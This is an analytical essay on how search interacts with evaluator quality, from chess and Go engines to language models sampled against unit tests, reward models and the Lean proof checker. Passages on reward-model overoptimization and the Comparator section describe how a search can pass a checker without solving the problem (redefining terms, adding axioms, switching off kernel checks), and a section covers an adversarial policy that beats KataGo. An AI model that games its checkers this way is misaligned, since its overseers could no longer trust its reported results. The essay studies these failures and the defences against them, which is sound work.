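*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) replaced the usual network with a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The model had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on games written out as text. Given a position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. In chess, it learned these estimates from Stockfish's evaluations. A Monte Carlo tree search used the estimates both to choose which lines to explore and to score them.

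Without search, the model reached about 2,923 Elo in chess. With 100 simulations it reached 2,988, and with 2,000 it reached 3,209, a gain of about 51 Elo per doubling over that range. Schultz and colleagues warn that the absolute ratings are inaccurate, because they are based on a list of fast games and the model with search is too slow to play at that speed. The table shows their internal ratings, where zero in each game is the rating of a search that scores positions with random playouts.

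| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,317 | 1,213 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | – | – |

In chess, the first 100 simulations added 118 points to the language model's strength, whereas Braun's network gained about 800. The language model had less to gain because it already estimates the result of every legal move, and those estimates come from Stockfish searches. In Connect Four, where the model alone was barely better than the random-game search, 100 simulations added 244 points. Schultz and colleagues suspected that the games' complexity caused this contrast between Connect Four and Hex.

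They also made one of the cleanest comparisons of a better and a worse evaluator in the same search. For each move the model spreads its estimate over 64 ranges of winning chances. A program can take the most likely range as the move's value or the average over all of them, and the average distinguishes between moves that would otherwise tie. In chess without search, averaging was worth about 50 Elo. With search it was better at every number of simulations, by 25 to 69 Elo. The network and the search were identical, and up to 2,000 simulations the search did not make up for the cruder reading of the network's output. (The first row of the table uses the most likely range and the other rows the average, so in chess about 50 of the first 118 points don't come from search.)

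In another version, the model wrote out a small search tree as text before choosing its move, with no separate search program. It played better as the tree grew, up to four moves wide and two plies deep.

### Stockfish's neural evaluation

Stockfish 12, released in 2020, adopted a neural evaluation but kept the alpha-beta search. The network is small, and most of its inputs record which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of them, so the program updates the network's first layer instead of recomputing it. Even so, evaluating a position takes longer than it did with the hand-written function.

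Forum members disagree about how much Stockfish gained from the change. In osvitashev's thread *Search speed vs evaluation complexity* (2023), Uski put Stockfish's speed at about 40% of the hand-written version's and its lead at 300 Elo. Frank Quisinsky gave a lead of 160 to 170 Elo in long games, although his sentence reverses the two versions, and expected it to shrink by 20 to 30 Elo if he doubled the time. A speed of 40% means about 1.3 fewer doublings of search. If each doubling is worth 50 Elo, the slowdown reduced the lead by about 66 Elo, and the gain at equal nodes was between about 225 and 365 Elo. The developers also improved the search between 2020 and 2023, so not all of this gain came from the network.

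*Lc0 with latest test30 nets is vastly superior positionally* includes a clearer comparison, in which only the evaluation changes. On a user's suite of positional problems, a development version of Stockfish scored 96 with its hand-written evaluation, 132 with its neural network alone, and 138 in a hybrid mode that still used the hand-written function in some positions. The network probably supplied positional knowledge that a few extra plies could not. Differences of about ten points mean little, because the suite measures solved problems rather than games and the older Stockfish 11 scored 110 with a hand-written function.

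Neural evaluation seems to have raised playing strength at a given node count without much changing the gain from doubling the nodes. In the ratings Braun took from Meloni's curve, Stockfish 13 gains 230 Elo between 10,000 and 20,000 nodes and 130 between 100,000 and 200,000. Houdini 3, which has a hand-written evaluation function, gained 237 between 8,000 and 16,000 nodes and 136 between 128,000 and 256,000. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different kinds of test.

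### Comparing programs by nodes

Node counts can be a poor guide to the relative strength of programs with different evaluators. In *Leela vs Stockfish*, Jon Mike (2019) limited Lc0 to one node per move, so it played its network's first choice. It beat Stockfish 10, which still had a hand-written evaluation, by 48.5 to 4.5 when Stockfish searched 750 nodes per move.

No fixed exchange rate makes the two kinds of node comparable, because the network's advantage per node shrinks as search increases. Braun's network with 100 searches played about as well as Stockfish 13 with 10,000 nodes, so one of its searches was worth about 100 Stockfish nodes. The rate was a little under 50 at 1,000 searches, about 10 at 10,000, and about 2 at 100,000. Stockfish gained 176 Elo per doubling between 10,000 and 200,000 nodes, while the network gained 80 per doubling between 100 and 100,000 searches.

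Braun estimates that 100,000 searches take about 3.5 seconds on one graphics card. Stockfish 13 needs about 200,000 nodes to match the network's strength at that setting, which takes a fifth of a second at a million nodes per second, a cautious figure for an ordinary processor. Braun's network therefore searches about half as many nodes as Stockfish but takes about 17 times as long.

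## Language models that search with imperfect checkers

A language model draws its text from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A simple search samples many complete answers, or extends many partial ones, and uses a checker to pick among them. The checker may be a proof checker, a second model trained to score answers, or a set of unit tests that run a program on sample inputs. Extra samples use compute, as extra nodes do in a game program, and the checker serves as the evaluation function.

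Language model search differs from game search in two ways. First, there is no opponent, so the search always favours high scores, whereas minimax alternates between the highest and the lowest. One right answer among thousands is enough if the checker can find it, but the search also favours wrong answers that the checker overrates. Second, the check may be exact, as when a proof checker verifies a complete proof.

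### Sampling until the checker accepts

Suppose that each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the checker accepts right answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. A sample is then both right and accepted with probability *pt*, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The model samples until the checker accepts something. Rejected samples don't affect later ones, so whenever the first acceptance comes, the accepted answer is right with probability

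*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This formula does not depend on the number of samples allowed. The table applies it to a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Chance that a sample is right | Questions answered correctly with one sample | Questions answered correctly with unlimited samples | Average samples until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 90% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 18% | 69% | 3.8 |
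| 5% | 4.5% | 32% | 7.1 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 8% | 9.3 |

More sampling helps at first, because a model that draws only one sample often has no accepted answer. After a few dozen samples at most, nearly every question has an accepted answer, and more compute doesn't help.

The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*, which is 9 here. Harder questions need a higher ratio to reach the same accuracy. With a ratio of 9, 90% of accepted answers are right if the model is right half the time, but only about 8% are if it is right once in a hundred attempts. Reaching 90% at *p* = 0.01 would take a ratio of 891, so with *t* at 0.9 the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand.

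*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one by sampling, whatever its budget, if the strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. With the checker in the table, a model that is right 20% of the time can never match one whose first answer is right 75% of the time. Search did better in chess, where one of Braun's small networks matched a network 13 times its size by searching 13 times as much.

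### Unit tests that miss errors

Stroebl and his co-authors tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks that come with unit tests. Enlarged versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many hidden tests. The study used the original tests as the checker and the enlarged sets to judge whether a program was correct. Most models generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

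One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer. The program passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but it failed the enlarged tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

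Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and for several models even unlimited sampling could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that pass despite being wrong. But the formula gives the same trend even if every model's wrong programs pass at the same rate, because a lower *p* alone makes an accepted answer less likely to be right.

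They also reported measurements for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. For this model, 58% of the HumanEval tasks were easy, and it wrote a correct program for these 87% of the time. On the other 42% it succeeded 13% of the time. The original tests accepted every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. One can calculate the chance of each outcome at each attempt from these values.

| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted program | Share of these that are hard | Accepted programs that are right |
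|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 99.5% | 38% |

Easy tasks have a program accepted early, so later acceptances come almost entirely from hard tasks. Sampling without limit raises the share of tasks with a correct program from 56% to 72%, but also raises the share with an incorrect one from 11% to 28%.

Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If an undetected bug does as much harm as a right program does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while more than half of the newly accepted programs are right, so the model should stop after two. If a bug does ten times as much harm, the share must exceed 91%, and the model should not try at all. These figures come from a simplified calculation. With the actual samples, and a bug that does four times as much harm as a right program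 does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. None of these limits include the cost of computing.

The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the limit holds for any model and checker with the same *p*, *t* and *f*. People wrote the tests, and a model that has to write its own may produce tests that reject correct programs as well as tests that accept incorrect ones.

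### Picking the highest score

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict. The usual method is then best-of-N, in which the model samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N can get worse as N grows, whereas the performance of sampling until the checker accepts an answer levels off.

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the checker scores every right answer 1 and almost every wrong answer 0. One sample in a thousand is a wrong answer with some feature that the checker overrates, and it scores 2. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the batch contains at least one right answer and no overrated one, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.799^N.

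| Samples | Right answer returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% |

A larger batch is more likely to contain an overrated answer, which the model then picks. If the model instead stopped at the first answer scoring at least 1, it would be right 99.5% of the time under any limit. The checker makes the same errors in both cases, and only the rule for using its scores differs.

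Errors of other kinds do less harm. Suppose that a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A higher score then still means higher expected quality, and the share of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real, and true quality keeps rising with N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this result to argue that simple noise could not explain its experiment, in which true quality rose and then fell.

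Gao and colleagues used reward models as checkers, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the large one, and used each small model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers. They could then compare the small models' scores with the large model's, which they treated as the true scores.

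For best-of-N, the true score followed

R = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the checker. The formula was chosen using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β).

Because *d* grows very slowly with the number of samples, a better checker can greatly extend the useful range of search. With a checker whose peak lies at *d* = 2, extra samples stop helping after about 150. If a better checker moves the peak to *d* = 4, and the formula holds that far, extra samples help up to about 24 million. α and β changed smoothly with the size of the checker, and larger checkers reached higher true scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiment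 gave no comparable law for the amount of training data. The results also depend on treating one model's scores as the truth, and that model makes errors too.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall mathematically. Let ε² be the checker's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers. An answer that the model gives with probability *q* turns up in a batch of N at most N*q* of the time, so selection can make a rare, misjudged answer up to N times as common. The squared error on the selected answers can therefore be up to N times ε². Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall from the best achievable quality is at most

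C/N + ε√N

C is large when the model seldom gives good answers. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second grows because the selected answer is more likely to be one the checker overrates. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the checker's error to an eighth quadruples the best number of samples. Huang and colleagues also proved, by constructing examples, that the loss can grow as the second term describes.

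In the experiments, the small language model Phi-3-Mini answered school and competition mathematics problems, and one of four reward models picked the best of 8,192 answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model without selection. The "cautious" columns refer to a remedy described below.

| Checker | School problems, best-of-N | School problems, cautious | Competition problems, best-of-N | Competition problems, cautious |
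|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the same model and the same amount of search, results on the school problems ranged from 5.6% worse to 13.1% better, depending on the checker. With OASST, accuracy on these problems rose with N and then fell below its starting point, while the scores OASST assigned kept rising. A checker's size predicts its quality poorly, since the 3-billion-parameter checker was by far the best on competition problems.

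The remedy is to choose at random among the high-scoring answers instead of always taking the top one. Each answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score minus a threshold, or zero if it scores below the threshold. A setting called β (unrelated to the β above) determines the threshold. Take four answers with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. At β = 0.05, the method always picks the first. At β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, and the method picks the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. At β = 0.4, the third has a chance as well. An overrated answer can still be chosen, but a larger batch no longer makes that nearly certain. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any fixed β, quality never drops below a certain level as N grows.

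In the table, the cautious method mostly limits the damage done by poor checkers. It can't add information that the checker lacks, and with OASST it gained less than 1% on the school problems. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N, which might have done better with a smaller N.

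### Checking partial solutions

A checker can also judge partial answers, which is closer to what a game program does. In beam search, the model writes the first step of a solution several times, the checker keeps the versions it rates highest, and the model extends each of those in several ways. This repeats until the solutions are finished. A good checker saves computation by discarding early mistakes, but it can also discard every path that leads to the right answer.

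In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. One kind of checker estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer, and another judged whether each step was correct. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the finished solutions.

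With a single finished solution, search had the higher coverage. On school problems, search with the checker that judged steps led by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On harder competition problems, search with the other kind of checker lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

The next table gives the coverage of search minus the coverage of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on competition problems. The last row is for a model and checkers trained only on levels 1 to 4.

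| Problem difficulty | Chance-estimating checker, 1 solution | Same, 32 solutions | Step-judging checker, 1 solution | Same, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search fell furthest behind repeated sampling on hard problems, where right answers are rare and search was meant to help most. This happened even though the comparison favours search, which generated eight candidate steps for each path it kept and so used far more compute for the same number of finished solutions.

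In most of these tests, search still improved as the number of finished solutions grew, but more slowly than repeated sampling did. Yu and colleagues found something closer to search pathology when they kept eight paths but generated more candidates at each step. Coverage then stopped improving and in some cases fell, presumably because overrated candidates took more of the eight places.

To find the cause, they completed partial solutions several times each and counted a partial solution as valid if any of its completions reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches guided by the chance-estimating checker, the model had produced at least one valid partial solution at some step, but the checker had discarded all the valid ones. These figures may be slightly too high, because a flawed partial solution can still lead to the right number by luck.

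Choosing paths partly at random helped here too. It raised the share of steps with at least one surviving valid path by 1.6 to 2.0 points on school problems and by up to 11.8 on unfamiliar competition problems. Another remedy, which gained 1.7 to 6.0 points, was to let the model finish each partial solution once and have the checker score the result. This resembles Shannon's rule of following captures to the end before evaluating a position. Yu and colleagues measured these gains at single steps, so the results don't show how many more problems a full search would solve. They also did not test larger checkers.

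High coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer, and it becomes accuracy only when that final check is exact. With 32 solutions and a poor checker, the model faces the best-of-N problem again.

### Checks that are exact, or nearly so

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, *f* is zero and every accepted answer is right, however small *p* is. The model then needs 1/(*pt*) samples on average, and is limited only by how many it can draw. If the checker rejects many right answers, the search takes more samples, but the results are no less reliable.

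Running a program to check an answer doesn't guarantee this. Two collections of unsolved mathematics problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, ask for objects such as graphs or formulas that are hard to find but easy to test. The second comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and includes only problems whose solutions software can verify, according to *About FrontierMath*. Search has worked on at least one of them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after two users obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, three other models also solved the problem in at least some attempts.

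But hand-written checks can misjudge answers. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value agrees with a known number to high precision, so it also needs a language model to reject answers that simply contain the number. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) cite these examples in *FrontierMath Erdős* to explain why they chose formal proofs instead.

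The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, picked them for difficulty and interest. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small core program in Lean, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof by fixed rules.

A long search may find ways to pass a checker without solving the problem. A submission could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's checks. To prevent this, a separate program called Comparator compiles the submission in isolation, requires the statement and every definition it uses to match a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The model runs in another container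 and passes on only the text of its proof.

The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel, Comparator or the isolation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs but that false acceptances will probably be extremely rare.

Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It made two to five attempts at each of another 56 conjectures, 172 in total, and solved none of them.

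Excluding problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time, 4 of the 182 repeated attempts succeeded, or about 2%. At that rate, only about 15% of the answers accepted by the checker from the first table would be right, and someone would have to find the real proofs among the false ones. By contrast, every proof that Lean accepted was valid. The compute for all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The attempts varied in budget and setup, so they don't show how much the success rate changes with compute, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic test.

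An exact checker tests a proof only against the formal statement. If that statement differs from the question the mathematician meant, a model can prove the wrong thing, and more sampling won't reveal the error. In an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search program on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. One of these concerned the density of a set of numbers, and "density" has several meanings. The program settled the question for two of them, and a third is still open. For the new benchmark, AI wrote 18 of the 68 formal statements and Bloom reviewed them.

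Formal checking also rejects correct arguments that a model cannot write in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its ordinary proof took 18 pages. A later formal version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a deep result that the paper could cite. This extra work lowers *t*, and in extreme cases no practical number of samples will produce an acceptable proof. Scores on this benchmark may therefore considerably understate what the models can prove.

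Programmers can use the same method when they can state in Lean exactly what a program should do. LeanEval, a benchmark from the organisation that develops Lean, includes software-verification tasks and also uses Comparator. Most software has no such specification, so unit tests remain the practical check.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes anyone's solutions, with or without AI and on any budget, so it cannot be used to separate the effect of more search from that of better models.

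## The record of Go programs

In computer Go, too, evaluators improved as search increased, but the record covers decades and includes more measurements. Go programs have used three kinds of evaluator in turn: hand-written rules, random games played to the end, and neural networks.

### Hand-written evaluation

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 board. Connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

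A chess program can get a rough evaluation by counting pieces. In Go, all stones are worth the same, and both players have about the same number of them for most of the game. The score depends on which groups will survive and who will control the empty areas, and the players may not settle this until a hundred moves later. If an evaluation function counts a doomed group of 20 stones as safe, its estimate of the margin is wrong by 40 points, because those 20 points go to the other player.

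Search couldn't easily make up for weak evaluation in Go, because the tree is so wide. From an empty board there are about 130,000 sequences of two moves and 17 billion of four. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta would have to evaluate about 260,000 positions to search four plies. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* describes a long-held opinion that fast searches of the whole board with little knowledge would fail against human experts. Programmers instead put more Go knowledge into their programs and used search mainly for local questions, such as whether a group can escape.

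GNU Go, a free program of this type, searches local fights more deeply at higher level settings. By one rough estimate, going from level 0 to the default level of 10 made it two ranks stronger, and the next four levels added less than one rank. (A rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player gets at the start.) Searching a local fight more deeply doesn't help the program judge how much that fight matters to the rest of the board.

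Looking ahead on the whole board may have helped GNU Go more. Users who ran a 16-move lookahead on a cluster reported winning four of eight games with a four-stone handicap, apparently against the ordinary program. But with only eight games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%, and they don't seem to have tested it against other opponents.

### Playouts as an evaluation function

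Monte Carlo programs avoid judging unfinished positions by playing the game to its end with random or nearly random moves, when the score is easy to count. Each such run is called a playout, and the share of playouts that a player wins serves as the evaluation. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) dates the combination of playouts with a growing search tree to 2006.

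The program repeats four steps until its time runs out. In the first, selection, it walks down the tree and chooses each move by the UCT formula given earlier, with *c* = √2. A move's value is its share of wins plus a bonus that shrinks as its visits increase. Suppose a position has 1,000 visits. A move with 60 wins in 100 visits has a value of 0.60 + 0.37 = 0.97, and one with 4 wins in 10 visits has a value of 0.40 + 1.18 = 1.58, so the program tries the second. If the second move still wins only 40% of the time after 100 visits, its value drops to about 0.77 and the program returns to the first.

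The second step is expansion, in which the program adds a position to the tree when the walk reaches one that is not yet there. The third is the playout from that position. The fourth is the update, in which the program adds one visit, and a win or a loss, to every move along the path. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

Playouts quickly produced strong programs. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) report that their program MoGo rose from 1650 to 2200 Elo on a 9×9 Go server between July and November 2006. Hardware improves little in four months, so most of the 550 points probably came from changes to the tree search and from playouts with more sensible moves.

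### Doubling the playouts

In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) played MoGo against a copy of itself with half as many playouts per move. The table adds the equivalent Elo gains.

| Playouts per move | 9×9 win rate | 9×9 Elo gain | 19×19 win rate | 19×19 Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
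| 4,000 to 8,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

The first doublings of the playout count add a lot of strength on the 19×19 board because 1,000 playouts allow, on average, fewer than three for each of the 361 opening moves. By 256,000 playouts, the gain per doubling has fallen to 60 Elo, less than on the small board.

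In chess, draws accounted for most of the flattening at the top of Houdini's rating curve, but they can't explain the flattening of MoGo's, because Go scoring normally includes a half-point that prevents draws. On the large board, MoGo's stronger copy won only 1.4 games for every one it lost, compared with about four for Houdini's stronger copy. Two copies that played almost perfectly would also split their games, but Couëtoux and his co-authors wrote three years later that Go programs were still far weaker than the best humans. More likely, both copies made the same mistakes, and doubling the playouts didn't correct them.

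Other measurements show gains from added search declining more gently. A post in the forum thread *Computer are strong?!* lists ratings for MoGo that rise from 2469 at 6.5 seconds per move to 2959 at seven minutes, about 82 Elo per doubling. The ratings clearly flatten only beyond that point. Improvement can stop sooner against other kinds of program. Bourki and colleagues cite a result by Hideki Kato, whose Monte Carlo program stopped improving against GNU Go as its playouts increased.

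They also tested their program for Havannah, another board game, with two kinds of playout. The slow playouts chose better moves and gave the best performance in practice. Going from 500 to 1,000 playouts added 97 Elo with fast playouts but only 52 with slow ones. Above 2,000 playouts the difference was within the margin of error. As with Hitech and Lotech, the weaker evaluator seems to have gained more from extra search at first.

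### Capturing races and standoffs

Playouts can be systematically wrong in a semeai, or capturing race. Each of two neighbouring groups can survive only by capturing the other, so each player tries to fill the other group's liberties first.

Suppose Black's group has five liberties, White's has three, and the race decides the game. Black needs three moves and White needs five, so Black wins even if White starts. But in a random playout, both players scatter their stones over the board, and the eight liberties fill up in random order. Black wins the race only if the last one to fill belongs to Black's group, which has probability 5/8, or 62.5%. With 100 playouts, the estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points. With 10,000 playouts, the standard error falls to about half a point, but the estimate is still close to 62.5%, while the correct value is 100%.

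This error can also change the program's move. If Black fills one of White's liberties, the playouts' estimate of Black's chances rises nine percentage points, to 5/7 (71.4%), but Black was already winning and should have played elsewhere. Playouts in real programs are less random, so their errors are smaller than in this model.

The tree search can correct the error by following the capturing race to the end. But either player can interrupt the race with moves elsewhere on the board, and the search has to examine each resulting order of moves separately.

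Bourki and his co-authors tested MoGo on two races that any beginner can judge. In the first, Black had to play in the race at once, and MoGo did so 32% of the time with 1,000 playouts. In the second, Black had already won the race by two liberties and needed to play elsewhere. MoGo did so every time with 1,000 playouts but only 58% of the time with 30,000. This is search pathology in a strong program on an ordinary position. With few playouts, MoGo's built-in move preferences may have outweighed the misleading results.

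Adding knowledge about races was harder than it sounds. Bourki and his colleagues wrote a solver that worked out who would win, and used it in two ways:

| Version of MoGo | First race, 1,000 playouts | Second race, 1,000 playouts | Second race, 30,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32% | 100% | 58% |
| Bonus for moves the solver recommends | 79% | 95% | 51% |
| Discard playouts that contradict the solver | 24% | 93% | 0% |
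| Both | 84% | 93% | 54% |

Discarding the playouts that contradicted the solver made the average result of the race correct. But a playout could match the solver's result even if Black had wasted two moves on the race, so MoGo still didn't detect that those moves were unnecessary. None of the modified versions won more than half its games against the original.

Some systematic errors come from the search rather than the playouts. Many Go programs of the time used a shortcut, RAVE, that credits a move with the results of every playout in which it appears later. In a position that Martin Müller posted, the only good move works if White plays it immediately but loses if White plays it later. RAVE gives the move a very low score, and Müller's program Fuego doesn't find it. But removing RAVE did not fix MoGo's trouble with races.

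*Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree* reports tests of ten leading programs from 2012 and 2013 on positions with two safe groups or with seki, a standoff in which neither player can capture the other without losing stones first. A few of the best programs solved most of the positions because their playouts already handled them. Whole-board search seldom solved a position that the playouts misjudged.

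### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Neural networks then replaced playouts. According to a reader's comment under *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), an early 12-layer network, trained to predict the moves of human professionals, beat GNU Go in 97% of games without looking ahead. It also beat Fuego in 12% of games when Fuego used 100,000 playouts per move. DeepMind's first AlphaGo combined networks with playouts and a search tree, and won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts and evaluated positions with a single network.

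Google DeepMind (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also published ratings for the network without search and for earlier versions of the program with search.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 4,858 |
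| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points, so the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The program therefore still needed search, even though its network was a very good evaluator and had learned to imitate that search.

These ratings cover only two points on the curve, so they don't give its slope. If the program ran between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations per move, the average gain was 128 to 160 Elo per doubling, similar to what Jones found in Hex. The first doublings were probably worth much more than the last. As in Braun's chess experiment, part of the gain comes from using the network's value output.

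### Hardware, search and evaluation changed together

Go programs improved faster than a projection from computing speed would suggest. *The New Chess World Champion*, a post from December 2014, measures the depth of a game by the number of 200-point Elo steps between a beginner and the world champion. Shogi, or Japanese chess, has 14 steps and Go has 25. Computers were then close to the best humans at shogi. Go's 11 additional steps equal 2,200 Elo, or 44 doublings of speed at 50 Elo each, which would take 99 years by the post's rounded figures. The post rejects this projection because better algorithms had also contributed to progress in chess, and a late addition mentions the new Go networks. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

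The history does not show how much of this progress came from evaluation. Between GNU Go and AlphaGo Zero, hardware became faster, tree search replaced local reading, and networks replaced hand-written rules and then playouts. These changes depended on each other, since a network of AlphaGo's size would have been too slow to train or run in 2006.

Some comparisons are more useful because the stronger program ran on similar or less powerful hardware. One is MoGo's 550-point gain in 2006. Another is AlphaGo Zero, which was rated 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee even though it played on 4 of Google's specialised AI chips and AlphaGo Lee played on 48. More computation during a game can't explain that difference, but DeepMind used a great deal of computation to train the better network.

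### KataGo's blind spot

A program can be far stronger than any human and still misjudge a whole class of positions. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network trained by self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained only to beat KataGo. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

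The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It defeats KataGo by steering the game into positions where KataGo has a large group that loops back on itself, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group.

| Visits per move by KataGo | Adversary's win rate | Games |
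|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judges the decisive positions more accurately with more search, and the adversary's win rate falls, but slowly. Converted to Elo, the win rates imply that KataGo gained 459 points against the adversary between 4,096 and 10 million visits, or about 41 per doubling. At that rate, it would need about 160 million visits, 16 times as many, to win half the games, and 10 million already take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Because the last match had only 50 games, the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 3 to 1,000.

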